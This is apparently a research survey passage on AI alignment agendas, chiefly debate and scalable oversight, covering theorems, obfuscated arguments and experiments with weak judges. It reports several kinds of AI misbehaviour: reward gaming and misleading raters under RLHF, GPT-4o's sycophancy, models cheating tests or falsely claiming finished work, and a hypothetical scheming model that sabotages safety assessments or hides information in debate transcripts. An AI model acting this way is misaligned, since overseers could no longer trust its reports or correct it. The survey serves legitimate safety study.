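# Scalable oversight, eliciting latent knowledge, automated interpretability and agent foundations compared

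## What the four agendas try to solve

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Most of its practical methods depend at some point on a person judging whether a system's output is good. This was adequate when language models wrote short summaries and answered factual questions. It becomes less adequate as models write large codebases and run research projects, because few people, and sometimes none, have the time or skill to check such work properly.

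Four research agendas respond to this difficulty. Scalable oversight is the search for ways that a weaker judge, helped by AI, can correctly assess a stronger system's work. The judge is the person or weaker model whose verdict supplies the training signal. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a model to report what it knows, including what its overseers cannot check. Automated interpretability uses AI models to produce and test explanations of how a neural network works internally. Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical work on what agents are and how they could reason, trust and be corrected.

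### Training on human approval

Developers usually train language models on human approval through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They start with a model that has learned to predict text, give it prompts, and pay people to rate or compare its responses. A second network, the reward model, learns to imitate those judgments. The developers then have the language model write many more responses, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

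OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) reports that people preferred InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, to a pretrained model a hundred times larger. The extra training took only about 20,000 hours of human feedback and less than 2% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3. The document also acknowledges that RLHF assumes people can accurately evaluate what the system does, and that where they cannot, a model may learn to produce what evaluators want to hear.

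Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, describe the problem in terms of three rewards. The oracle reward reflects what the developer wants, such as a correct answer, and establishing it usually takes several experts with no time limit. The human reward is the rating that one person gives in a few minutes. The proxy reward is the automatic score that training maximises. If the proxy follows the oracle closely, training makes the model better at its task. If it doesn't, training still favours whatever raises the score, and when human raters miss the same errors that the proxy misses, their approval also rises while correctness stays the same.

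Something like this happened with ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's early explanation, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), was that several changes had together weakened the reward signal that kept such behaviour in check. One of them was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which can favour agreeable answers. The update had done well in standard evaluations and in trials with a small group of users. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the positive results and released it. The company began to withdraw the update three days later.

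It is less settled how strongly ordinary RLHF pushes a model toward misleading its judges. Wen and colleagues trained a model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, then gave human evaluators three minutes to judge each one. In the version that used a general reward model, the evaluators accepted 46.7% of wrong answers before training and 70.2% after it, while correctness barely improved. But *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Fluri, Chandna and Carroll, 2026) reports serious faults in the code. The reward model never received the story, and the language model received stories cut so short that 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. When Fluri and colleagues supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the model no longer gamed the reward.

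The critics did not repeat the human part of the study, and they re-ran only one of its three settings. Still, the original percentages are not a usable measure of what normal training does. The critics do not dispute the incentive itself. In one of their control runs, which used the newer model but still had the stories missing or cut, training no longer produced reward gaming, but accuracy hardly rose above chance because the judge lacked the information it needed to teach the model to be right.

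### A model that assesses its successor

Suppose a company has just trained Agent N+1, a more capable successor to its model Agent N, and asks Agent N whether the new model is safe to deploy. Agent N delivers several hundred pages of code, experiments and measurements, and concludes that Agent N+1 is very unlikely to be scheming. Someone then has to decide whether to believe it. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls such a document an overall safety assessment. One form of it is the more familiar safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a stated setting.

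The example is simplified but no longer far-fetched. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Casper and Mindermann (2026) write that leading developers increasingly use AI internally to oversee other AI, including for safety evaluations, and that the people in charge may struggle to verify this oversight.

Bowkis and colleagues use "scheming" to mean covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. (Some writers reserve the word for a model that behaves well in training to gain power later.) Isolated bad behaviour is common but does not count as scheming. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own test reports from April 2026, in which models were given impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned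 to me* (2026), by Ryan Greenblatt, describes models that oversell their work and leave out its problems, mostly on larger and more difficult tasks. None of this behaviour requires a hidden plan, so an analysis from Agent N could be badly wrong even if Agent N is not scheming.

Some parts of the analysis are much easier to check than others. Bowkis and colleagues build on a distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks that Jan Leike wrote about in November 2024 on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. People can verify success on a crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing code that runs an experiment, whereas a fuzzy task has no clear criteria for success. Many fuzzy tasks are harmless. For example, anyone can see whether a photograph contains a bus without being able to define one. The problem is hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, on which human judgement is systematically flawed.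 Bowkis and colleagues cite nineteenth-century physicists, who widely accepted a luminiferous aether that no evidence supported.

Agent N's report contains both kinds of work. A reviewer can rerun the code, but will find it far harder to judge how much an experiment on a model organism reveals about Agent N+1. A model organism is a model deliberately given a known flaw so that researchers can test methods for finding it, and Agent N+1 may have quite different flaws or none. Research on making models more capable has less of this problem because benchmarks measure capability fairly directly. The direct test of alignment would be to put Agent N+1 where it could do serious harm and watch, which would be irresponsible. Researchers instead measure proxies for alignment and then judge what the proxies mean.

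Training itself can also go wrong in two ways, which alignment researchers treat as separate problems. Outer alignment is the problem of specifying the right training signal. If the company rewarded Agent N for safety analyses that reviewers approved, it rewarded persuasive analyses, whether or not they were correct. Inner alignment is the problem of getting a model to pursue what the signal rewards. Even with a perfect signal, Agent N might have learned some other objective that earned the same reward during training, such as doing careful work when someone is likely to check. Training scores cannot distinguish the two objectives as long as both lead to the same behaviour.

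The 2025 research agenda of UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, makes the same division without using those names. To trust a system trained through debate, in which AI systems argue before a judge, a developer has to show that debate rewards correct answers, that training taught the system to debate well, and that it will behave similarly in deployment. The first claim concerns outer alignment, and the other two fall roughly under inner alignment.

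### Where each agenda would act

Scalable oversight tries to help the company's reviewer judge Agent N's analysis. The company might give the reviewer an AI assistant that looks for flaws, or have a second model attack the report so that the reviewer only has to rule on the disputed points. There is early evidence that this kind of help has some effect. OpenAI reported in 2022 that people found 50% more flaws in summaries, on average, when a model wrote criticisms of them. If the approach succeeds, a judge could supply a correct training signal for work well beyond the judge's own ability. This assumes that the work breaks down into pieces the judge can rule on correctly, and that those rulings combine into a sound verdict on the whole.

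Agent N's computations may already represent the fact that one key experiment is worthless, while its analysis omits this because reviewers approve of clean results. ELK aims for a model that answers truthfully when asked what is wrong with the report, even where no reviewer could catch a false answer. This assumes that the model holds the knowledge in a form that training can connect to plain answers, and that some training method can favour the true answer over the one a human would believe. UK AISI treats honesty as roughly the shared target of debate and of work by the Alignment Research Center, which posed the ELK problem. It adds that honesty is not enough for automated research, because an honest AI researcher can be mistaken.

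A third source of evidence is the network's activations. A neural network processes an input in layers, and an activation is the list of numbers it computes at one layer. No engineer chose what those numbers stand for, and a large model has too many for people to study one by one, so automated interpretability uses other AI models to explain them. In the example, researchers could examine the activations of Agent N while it writes, or those of Agent N+1 while Agent N tests it. The aim is to get evidence about a model that does not depend on the model's own account. This approach assumes that the explanations are faithful, meaning that they match what the network computes and do not merely sound plausible, and that people can rely on the AI that writes them.

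Researchers in agent foundations start from the terms in the report's conclusion. They ask what would have to be true of a trained network for it to have an objective, hidden or otherwise, and on what grounds one reasoner could trust a successor that can think of things it cannot. They also ask what would make an agent corrigible, meaning disposed to accept correction or shutdown without resisting or manipulating its overseers. If this work succeeds, it would provide a precise theory of the properties that the other agendas try to train for or detect. The work relies on results about idealised agents carrying over to the systems that companies build, which many machine-learning researchers doubt will happen.

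### The plan to have AI do the research

Agent N's report belongs to a larger plan. In March 2022 Leike, then at OpenAI, proposed a "minimal viable product" for alignment, an AI system just aligned and capable enough to speed up the research needed to align its more capable successors. OpenAI adopted the idea that August, arguing that a permanent solution to alignment is probably very hard to find, that evaluating alignment research is substantially easier than producing it, and that people could therefore move from doing the research to reviewing it. The system would need human-level ability only in the relevant fields. OpenAI also said the plan might fail because AI assistance could amplify subtle biases in the assistant, or because the least capable models that can help might already be too dangerous if poorly aligned.

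OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, that would build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to the effort. Scalable oversight would supply the training signal for tasks that people find difficult to evaluate. Automated interpretability would search the trained model for problematic internals, alongside an automated search for problematic behaviour. The team would also deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its methods detected them. The announcement mentions neither ELK nor agent foundations, and it calls the alignment of superintelligence "fundamentally a machine learning problem", which is close to the opposite of the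 view behind agent foundations.

The programme lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people. The Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous* (Kahn, 2024) reported, citing half a dozen people familiar with the work, that the team never received anything close to the promised share of computing power and that managers repeatedly refused its requests for more. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's questions.

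After the team disbanded, Carlsmith (2025) took up Leike's milestone in *Can we safely automate alignment research* and set it at or above the level of top human experts. He hopes that AI can do much of the research that experiments can test, and that this work will help people safely automate the conceptual research, where neither experiments nor formal proofs settle much.

Bowkis and colleagues lay out the procedure, drawing on several such proposals. Many copies of Agent N work with human researchers on aligning Agent N+1. Together they produce an overall safety assessment, or more precisely, a calibrated estimate of the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming, given the evidence. If the estimate is good enough, the company deploys Agent N+1, which then helps to assess Agent N+2. The assessment must then also cover whether people will be able to evaluate the new agent's research well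 enough to trust the next assessment. In the early rounds, people choose the research directions and put the evidence together. In later rounds, agents invent the methods and metrics and write more of the assessments, while people act more like a funding body reviewing the results of a grant.

The plan needs a trustworthy Agent 0, because a scheming one can sabotage everything that follows. It also needs each step in capability to be small enough that Agent N can do the research its successor requires. If a step is too large, the researchers fail but at least know it. Bowkis and colleagues worry more about a convincing assessment with errors that nobody notices.

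Leike, by now at Anthropic, is more hopeful. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he argues that people don't have to align a superintelligence directly if they can build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. Because the model's work would be at a human level, experts could still read and understand it. He concedes that his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, though it focused its scalable oversight research on them for a good part of 2025, and that aligning models whose actions people no longer understand remains unsolved. But he argues that researchers can now measure progress in many areas of alignment, so automated researchers can be useful before anyone solves the fuzzy cases. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that alignment is not yet good enough to let AI take over from here,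 and that the field needs ways to turn computing power into better honesty, intent-following and monitoring rather than a single clever idea.

Much of the disagreement is about OpenAI's 2022 premise that judging alignment research is easier than doing it. The premise is plainly true when judging means rerunning Agent N's code, but it may be false when judging means deciding what Agent N's experiments imply about Agent N+1. If it is false, a reviewer's approval has the same weakness as a rater's approval in RLHF. Whether any of the four agendas can fix that weakness depends on the problem it claims to solve, what it assumes, what experiments or proofs have shown so far, and what is still missing.

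## Debate and task decomposition

OpenAI's premise that judging research is easier than doing it may hold for small parts of a report even if it fails for the whole. A reviewer who cannot assess Agent N's several hundred pages may be able to say whether one function returns the right value, or whether one study had a control group. Several proposals for scalable oversight use this by breaking a large question into smaller ones until a weak judge can answer them. They differ mainly in who chooses the smaller questions and how many of them the judge has to see.

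### Building up from small answers

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed iterated amplification in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. A person receives a question that is too large to answer alone, such as which risks matter most in a hundred-page design document. The person writes a subquestion, and a copy of the current model answers it. After several exchanges, the person combines the replies into an answer to the original question, and the developers train the model to give that answer by itself.

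At the start the model's replies are useless, so it learns only from questions that the person can answer unaided. Once it can handle those, the person can split slightly harder questions into pieces for it to answer, then combine its answers to make the next training data. Each round splits a question only once, but the model answering the pieces has already learned from earlier splits. If all goes well, the final model approximates an enormous team of copies of the person, each working on a small piece. Training keeps the answers and discards the decomposition, so the model doesn't have to reason as such a team would. To save labour, a second model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers, and it produces most of the training data.

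Christiano and colleagues tried this on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. The model learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers, and it needed tens of thousands of example decompositions rather than tens of millions of labelled answers. The experiment is evidence that the training loop can be stable, but it doesn't show whether people can split up realistic tasks, because a hand-written algorithm did the splitting.

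In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed recursive reward modelling, which splits up the work of judging an answer rather than the work of producing it. Developers train a first agent on a narrow task that people can judge without help. That agent then helps people judge a second agent on a broader task, and so on. For Agent N's report, one helper might rerun the statistics while another compares the cited papers with what the report attributes to them. The reviewer would combine their findings into a score, and training would proceed as in RLHF.

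This works only if each helper's job is simpler and narrower than that of the agent it helps to judge, and if evaluating work is easier than producing it. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) notes that every level relies on feedback from the level below, so an early helper's mistake can affect all the later ones. In both methods, the person also mostly takes the helpers' answers on trust because nobody has an incentive to attack them, whereas debate adds an opponent who does.

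### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two models each answer the same question. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and a human judge decides which model gave the most true, useful information. The game is zero-sum, and the developers train both models to win. Neither model has an assigned side, so both may give the same answer. After training, the developers can use a model's opening answer without running the debate. They can also save human time by training a reward model to judge most of the training debates.

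Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question of where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The full case for either destination is a large tree of points and counterpoints, but the debate follows only one branch, so the judge never hears about the beaches or the price of flights. A debater who abandons the branch for a new argument loses. If both debaters pick their best move each time, the end of the branch is evidence about the whole tree, much as an amateur can tell which of two Go professionals is stronger from the final score.

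Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues held that this claim should be tested in each setting. In their own small test, debate over handwritten digits raised the accuracy of a weak image classifier from 59.4% to 88.9%.

### What a weak judge could decide in theory

They also proved a theorem about an idealised version of the game, in which the judge is an algorithm that runs in polynomial time. Its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question, which is the usual theoretical standard for a feasible computation. Alone, such a judge can decide only problems that are quick to solve. If one model proposes solutions, the judge can also decide problems whose solutions are quick to check. Each further move by an opponent extends the range, and with a polynomial number of moves the judge can decide every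 problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. These problems include perfect play in any game of limited length and simulations with exponentially many steps.

Counting primes shows how this is possible. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below 2¹⁰⁰ and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range, which fixes the number in the upper half. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob picks out a wrong one. Alice then divides that half in the same way. After 100 rounds a single number remains, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The judge has done some addition and subtraction and one primality test, whereas counting the primes directly would involve about 10³⁰ numbers.

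In theory, the judge's time is not the obstacle to debate, because the judge does not have to read the whole exchange. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that any problem debate can decide can be decided with a judge who inspects a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size.

The debaters' work can take a long time, because Bob can say which half contains the error only if he knows the true count for each half, and no known method computes that quickly for large numbers. The theorem assumes "optimal play", meaning that both debaters have unlimited computing power and always choose the best move. It also assumes that the judge is always right about the last statement. Irving and colleagues called the result an analogy and did not expect trained models to reach all of PSPACE.

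### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) described what happened when people debated physics problems. Dishonest debaters found many tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to block them. For example, some debaters made ambiguous statements and later chose whichever meaning suited them. To prevent this, the researchers added cross-examination, which lets the opponent question a copy of the debater saved earlier in the debate, which doesn't know what was said afterwards. With human debaters, a teammate had to stand in for the copy. But the researchers found no remedy for obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments known to contain a flaw that neither the judge nor the opposing debater can locate.

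Barnes and Christiano give a recipe in formal logic for defending a false claim F. The debater, Alice, picks a statement A that, as far as anyone in the debate knows, is equally likely to be true or false. She asserts both A and "if A, then F", which together imply F. Since F is false, exactly one of the two assertions is false, but nobody can tell which without knowing whether A is true. Alice then defends each assertion in the same way, using new unknown statements. After ten rounds of splitting, she has 1,024 steps, of which exactly one is false, and every step looks equally likely to be the false one.

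Suppose the argument has 1,000 steps, and the judge initially thinks it is equally likely to be sound or to have exactly one bad step. Bob is sure that F is false, perhaps because he has solved many similar problems, but he can give any particular step only a 0.1% chance of being wrong. If the judge checks one step at random and finds it correct, the probability that the argument is sound rises from 50% to about 50.03%. After 100 correct steps, it is roughly 53%. The judge must check nearly 950 steps to reach 95%, so the debate saves almost no work.

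Bob's protest that the argument has a flaw he can't locate doesn't help the judge either, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about a sound argument. The judge can't rely on the argument's length, because honest arguments in these debates could also be long, and an error at almost any point could ruin them. Barnes and Christiano believed they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they studied. A reply under their post extends the problem to amplification, where a decomposition may contain subquestions the model can't answer, and an overseer may have to unpack the entire tree to find out.

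They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is either small enough for random checks to find a flaw or robust enough to be right unless it has many flaws. Later theoretical work turned each condition into a protocol.

### Writing out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduces the protocol for small arguments. In its simplest form, Alice writes out the complete argument, with each step in a form that a person could judge. Bob names one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Because Alice leaves nothing to expand later, any flaw must be in a step she has already written, and Bob can find it by going through the steps one at a time.

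Doubly-efficient debate is so named because both the debaters and the judge can be efficient. If solving the problem takes T steps, an honest debater needs time of order T log T, while the judge needs a fixed number of human judgements, however large T is. An honest debater working within that time wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The result assumes that the debaters can accurately predict what a person would say about each step.

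Because people disagree, Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a version with probabilities. In their example, Alice reviews the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves out a study and claims that three-quarters of people would find a clear flaw in its method. If Bob objects, the judge asks human raters, and Alice wins if the share who find such a flaw is close enough to three-quarters.

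In a long argument, many small errors of this kind can add up to a wrong conclusion. The theorem therefore requires that if the probability of every human judgement shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final answer shifts by less than Kδ, for some modest K. The number of human judgements then grows with K² rather than with the length of the argument, but it can still be very large. Taken literally, the published protocol with K = 1 draws about 20 million samples of the one disputed judgement. Constants in proofs like this are often far larger than necessary, so the theorem can't be used to estimate how many judgements a working system would need.

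A more basic limitation is that Alice must be able to write down the whole argument. She could do this for a legal contract. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a computation may be short when an AI can judge each step, yet too long to write down once it is expanded into steps a person can judge. In those cases the debaters can explore only part of the argument, and obfuscation becomes possible again.

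### Putting probabilities on the steps

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by giving the debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, answers the question and splits her case into a few subclaims. Bob, the estimator, first states how likely the main claim is to be true, and then how likely the subclaims are, singly and in combination. He does not have to find a flaw. Alice says whether his estimate for the claim under discussion was too high or too low, and chooses the subclaim on which the debate continues. In each round she earns a reward if Bob's new probabilities conflict with his previous estimate in the direction she named. In the last round, a human judgement replaces Bob's new probabilities.

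Consider the argument with 1,000 steps again. Bob can now reply that Alice's conclusion is almost certainly false, that exactly one step is bad, and that each step has a 0.1% chance of being the bad one. These estimates are consistent with one another. To earn a substantial reward, Alice would have to pick the step where Bob is badly wrong, and she does not know which it is. On nearly any step she picks, his estimate is off by only a tenth of a percentage point. Under the earlier rules Bob lost if neither debater could locate the flaw, and now Alice does. (The real protocol would reach the 1,000 steps over several rounds with a few subclaims in each, because the computation Bob needs grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in a round.)

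But a dishonest Bob could treat a sound argument the same way, spreading a little doubt over 1,000 true steps and rejecting the conclusion. To rule this out, the theorem requires that an honest Alice can split her case stably. A decomposition is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. Suppose a claim about a drug counts as true if most published studies support it, and two-thirds do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the claim, so ρ is 4. If a claim depends on every one of 1,000 steps, a 0.1% doubt about each can be enough to overturn it, so ρ is 1,000.

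Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if the decomposition is stable and Alice can answer every subclaim, she can expect a reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ over d rounds, whatever Bob does. They also prove that, for any strategy Alice uses, some Bob with not much more computing power than she has can limit her average reward to 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error. Alice therefore does best by answering correctly, and at equilibrium she does so on all but a small fraction of questions.

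Stability matters only for rewarding Alice when she is honest, because Bob can defeat a false argument whether or not it is stable. If Alice knows the right answer but can only defend it with a fragile chain of steps, the protocol rejects it, which is safe but unhelpful. Mathematical proofs are typically fragile. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and use debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

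The main theorem in the earlier preprint defined stability with the wrong kind of probabilities. Three of the paper's present authors found and fixed the error, and a revision of July 2026 includes the correction. The proof shows that a good and reasonably small Bob exists, but not that training will find him, because it constructs Bob through a procedure that needs the true answers at every stage. Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's, so the paper recommends updating him several times for every update to Alice. The guarantee is an average over many questions, so it does not protect any particular one.

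### How sensitive an argument may be

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes several of these weaknesses with a simpler protocol for the same stable problems. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and states an answer to each. Bob calculates how easily errors in those answers could change the conclusion, using fractional block sensitivity, a quantity from complexity theory that is equivalent to stability. If the result is above an agreed limit ρ, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities given by the same calculation, and the debate continues on that subclaim until it reaches a question that a person can judge.

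In their example, a claim is true if most of 99 papers support it. If Alice says 66 do and the claim is false, she must have misreported at least 17 of the 66. Bob picks one of the 66 at random and has a better than one-in-four chance of picking a false report. If she says only 50 papers support the claim, a single false report would reverse the majority, so Bob objects that the argument is too sensitive and wins.

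Over d levels of splitting, Bob catches a false answer with a probability of at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and five levels, at least one debate in 1,024 on average exposes the false answer, and several thousand repetitions make exposure very likely. That is far fewer than the roughly 9.5 billion endpoints in a full tree with 99 branches at each of five levels. Bob only has to understand how the argument fits together, not which subclaims are false. The guarantee holds for each individual question, and honesty is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does.

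Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgement as a black box, using people's answers but not how they reach them. Any such protocol needs on the order of ρᵈ human judgements. For a 1,000-step argument in which every step is essential, that is about 1,000 judgements, no fewer than checking every step. Better debate rules therefore can't solve the obfuscation problem for fragile arguments. Getting around the limit would require exploiting some known structure in human judgement, and Li and colleagues think the classical method for doing this is unlikely to carry over to people.

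Debate relies on two equally capable models, at least one of which is truthful, and Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) argue that this may be unrealistic. Their paper, *How to Avoid Debate*, proves that a single untrusted model can convince a weak verifier of the result of a long computation, provided the result would stay the same if a small fraction ε of the human answers in it were wrong. Roughly, the model commits to a record of those answers before the verifier chooses which ones to check. In the most efficient version for this setting, the number of checks is proportional to 1/ε. However, someone has to specify the whole computation in advance. That is possible for reviewing 99 papers by fixed rules, but much less so for an open-ended question, where debaters can work out the decomposition as they go.

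### Errors that the proofs do not cover

These protocols aim to get the right answer to the question under debate, but a debater may also be able to use the exchange for other purposes. In the probabilistic version of doubly-efficient debate, Alice's estimates need only be approximately right. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) proves that she can shift them slightly up or down without hurting her chance of winning, and that the pattern of shifts can carry information unrelated to the question. Each round can carry only a tiny amount, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. If Agent N were scheming, it could give correct answers and still use the transcript to influence whoever reads it. The paper adds a test for estimates that keep deviating in one direction, which reduces the information a debater can hide this way but does not eliminate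 it.

A larger gap is that all the guarantees treat whatever answers people would give to a debate's final questions as correct. Occasional slips do little harm, because a robust conclusion can survive a few wrong answers, but the mistakes people make on hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks are systematic, which is a serious problem. If physicists who believed in the aether had judged a debate about it, a debater who correctly predicted their verdicts would have counted as honest under these rules. Training could make this worse, because a debater that wins by leading the judge to questions people usually get wrong will learn to do it more often.

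Brown-Cohen and colleagues' work on doubly-efficient debate left open whether a protocol could tolerate a judge who is wrong about some questions. Irving and colleagues had already worried that people rate an argument partly by whether they believe its conclusion. They suggested taking majority votes, choosing judges by ability and training them. A majority vote helps when judges make independent mistakes but not when they all make the same one. Irving and colleagues also wanted judges to reward a debater who successfully argues that a question cannot be settled. That would be valuable for safety assessments, but judges would have to recognise the questions on which their own judgement is poor.

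No one knows how many important questions have stable decompositions, either. Barnes and Christiano distinguish knowledge that comes from step-by-step reasoning from knowledge that comes from seeing patterns in a great deal of data. An experienced physicist may be right to feel 90% confident in an answer because the problem resembles hundreds of others, yet have no argument that a layperson could check. Agent N's view that a model organism resembles Agent N+1 in the relevant ways could be knowledge of this second kind. If Agent N has to defend that view in small steps, the argument may bear little relation to its actual grounds for the view, and the whole case may depend on one doubtful analogy. Barnes and Christiano thought debate could not verify such knowledge case by case, so overseers would need some reason to trust what the model has learned from its data.

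## Experiments with weaker judges and weaker teachers

The theorems about debate assume that both sides play well and that people answer the final questions correctly. Experiments can test how actual judges and models behave, but researchers need to know the right answers to score a judge's verdicts, and scalable oversight is meant for work where nobody knows them. Researchers therefore choose questions with known answers and handicap the judge by recruiting people without the relevant expertise, hiding a relevant text from the judge, or using a smaller model as the judge.

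### Non-experts with an unreliable assistant

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a design called sandwiching, which uses a model whose ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help. For example, they might try to get sound medical advice from it without asking a doctor or reading the medical literature. The experts judge the results only at the end. A method that repeatedly brings non-experts up to expert level might also let experts supervise a model more capable than they are.

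In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues ran a simplified version, with an answer key instead of experts. Five people answered multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU benchmark. Another five answered questions from the QuALITY dataset about stories of roughly 5,000 words, with five minutes for each question. Each person answered 100 questions alone and 100 while able to chat with a 52-billion-parameter assistant that often made mistakes.

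On the exam questions, people scored 57% alone and 75% with the assistant, whose best score alone was 66%. On the stories, people scored 49% alone and 77% with the assistant, which scored 67% alone. Pooling the assisted answers by confidence raised the scores to 78% on the exam questions and 86% on the stories, still below the estimated expert scores of 90% and 93.5%.

These figures come from only four people per task, because Bowman and colleagues left out one person in each group who did far better than the others without help. The participants also saw the correct answer after every question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the assistant worked. Someone overseeing superhuman work would not get this feedback. Even with this feedback, participants sometimes believed false claims that the assistant made confidently, and the pooled exam answers with the highest possible confidence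 were right only 81% of the time.

Later work has extended the design beyond quizzes. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), non-experts describe software they want and a model writes the requirements document, which is closer to a task with no answer key.

### Debates about a hidden story

Two early experiments with short debates found no clear benefit for judges. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported more success with skilled human debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team. Two debaters read a QuALITY story and defended different answers to a question about it. The judge could not read the story, but the debaters could show short quotations that the software verified.

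The experiment compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer while the judge asks questions. The adviser has a 50% chance of being assigned the wrong answer. Consultancy imitates a bad case of RLHF, where a rater hears one persuasive side and can't tell whether it is true. Judges chose correctly in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, judges chose correctly in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, so debate made no difference. GPT-4 quoted little useful evidence and was bad at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when it defended a wrong answer, compared with 60% when a person did.

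Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, improved debates between models by generating 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most persuasive. Human judges were then right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help. Model judges were right 76%, 54% and 48% of the time. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. This matters for training because a developer without an answer key can reward persuasion but can't directly reward truth.

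In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael, the first author of the 2023 study, discusses a weakness in the consultancy result. The model that judged the consultants believed them about 90% of the time, whatever they said. He and his colleagues later trained a better-calibrated judge and fine-tuned a Llama model to debate, and accuracy still rose with the debaters' skill.

Debate is unusually well suited to questions about a story the judge cannot see, because the judge mainly lacks information and an honest debater can supply it with one certified sentence that the opponent cannot alter. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without certified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story. If the judge can already see everything, debate can help only by improving the judge's reasoning, and a weak judge may be unable to follow the better argument.

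Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested this on nine tasks, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater and mostly weaker models as judges. Debate beat consultancy throughout, but consultancy is easy to beat because half the consultants have to defend a wrong answer. Debate also beat a harder baseline, the judge answering alone, on the three tasks where only the debaters could see a text, for every judge except the weakest. Giving the judge the text worked better still. On questions in mathematics, logic and general knowledge, where the debaters had no extra information, GPT-3.5 judged somewhat better after a debate than alone, while Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no statistically significant gain. Extra rounds of argument made no significant difference.

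### Newer debates with nothing hidden

The models in those experiments are now several generations old, and newer studies are more detailed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues collected judgements from 507 people in five experiments about little-known scientific and technical developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposing answers to questions such as whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only funded exploratory research. About half the judges began with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

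Debate raised the share of correct choices from 41.3% to 57.6%, while the share under consultancy stayed roughly unchanged at about 50%. Debate can therefore overcome some misconceptions, but 57.6% is still a poor score on a question with two options. Weighted voting among several people did better, at 65.3%. Carro and colleagues also report a smaller rise on related questions, but it was not statistically significant. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) similarly found that people's accuracy in judging claims about COVID-19 rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debate and fell slightly after consultancy.

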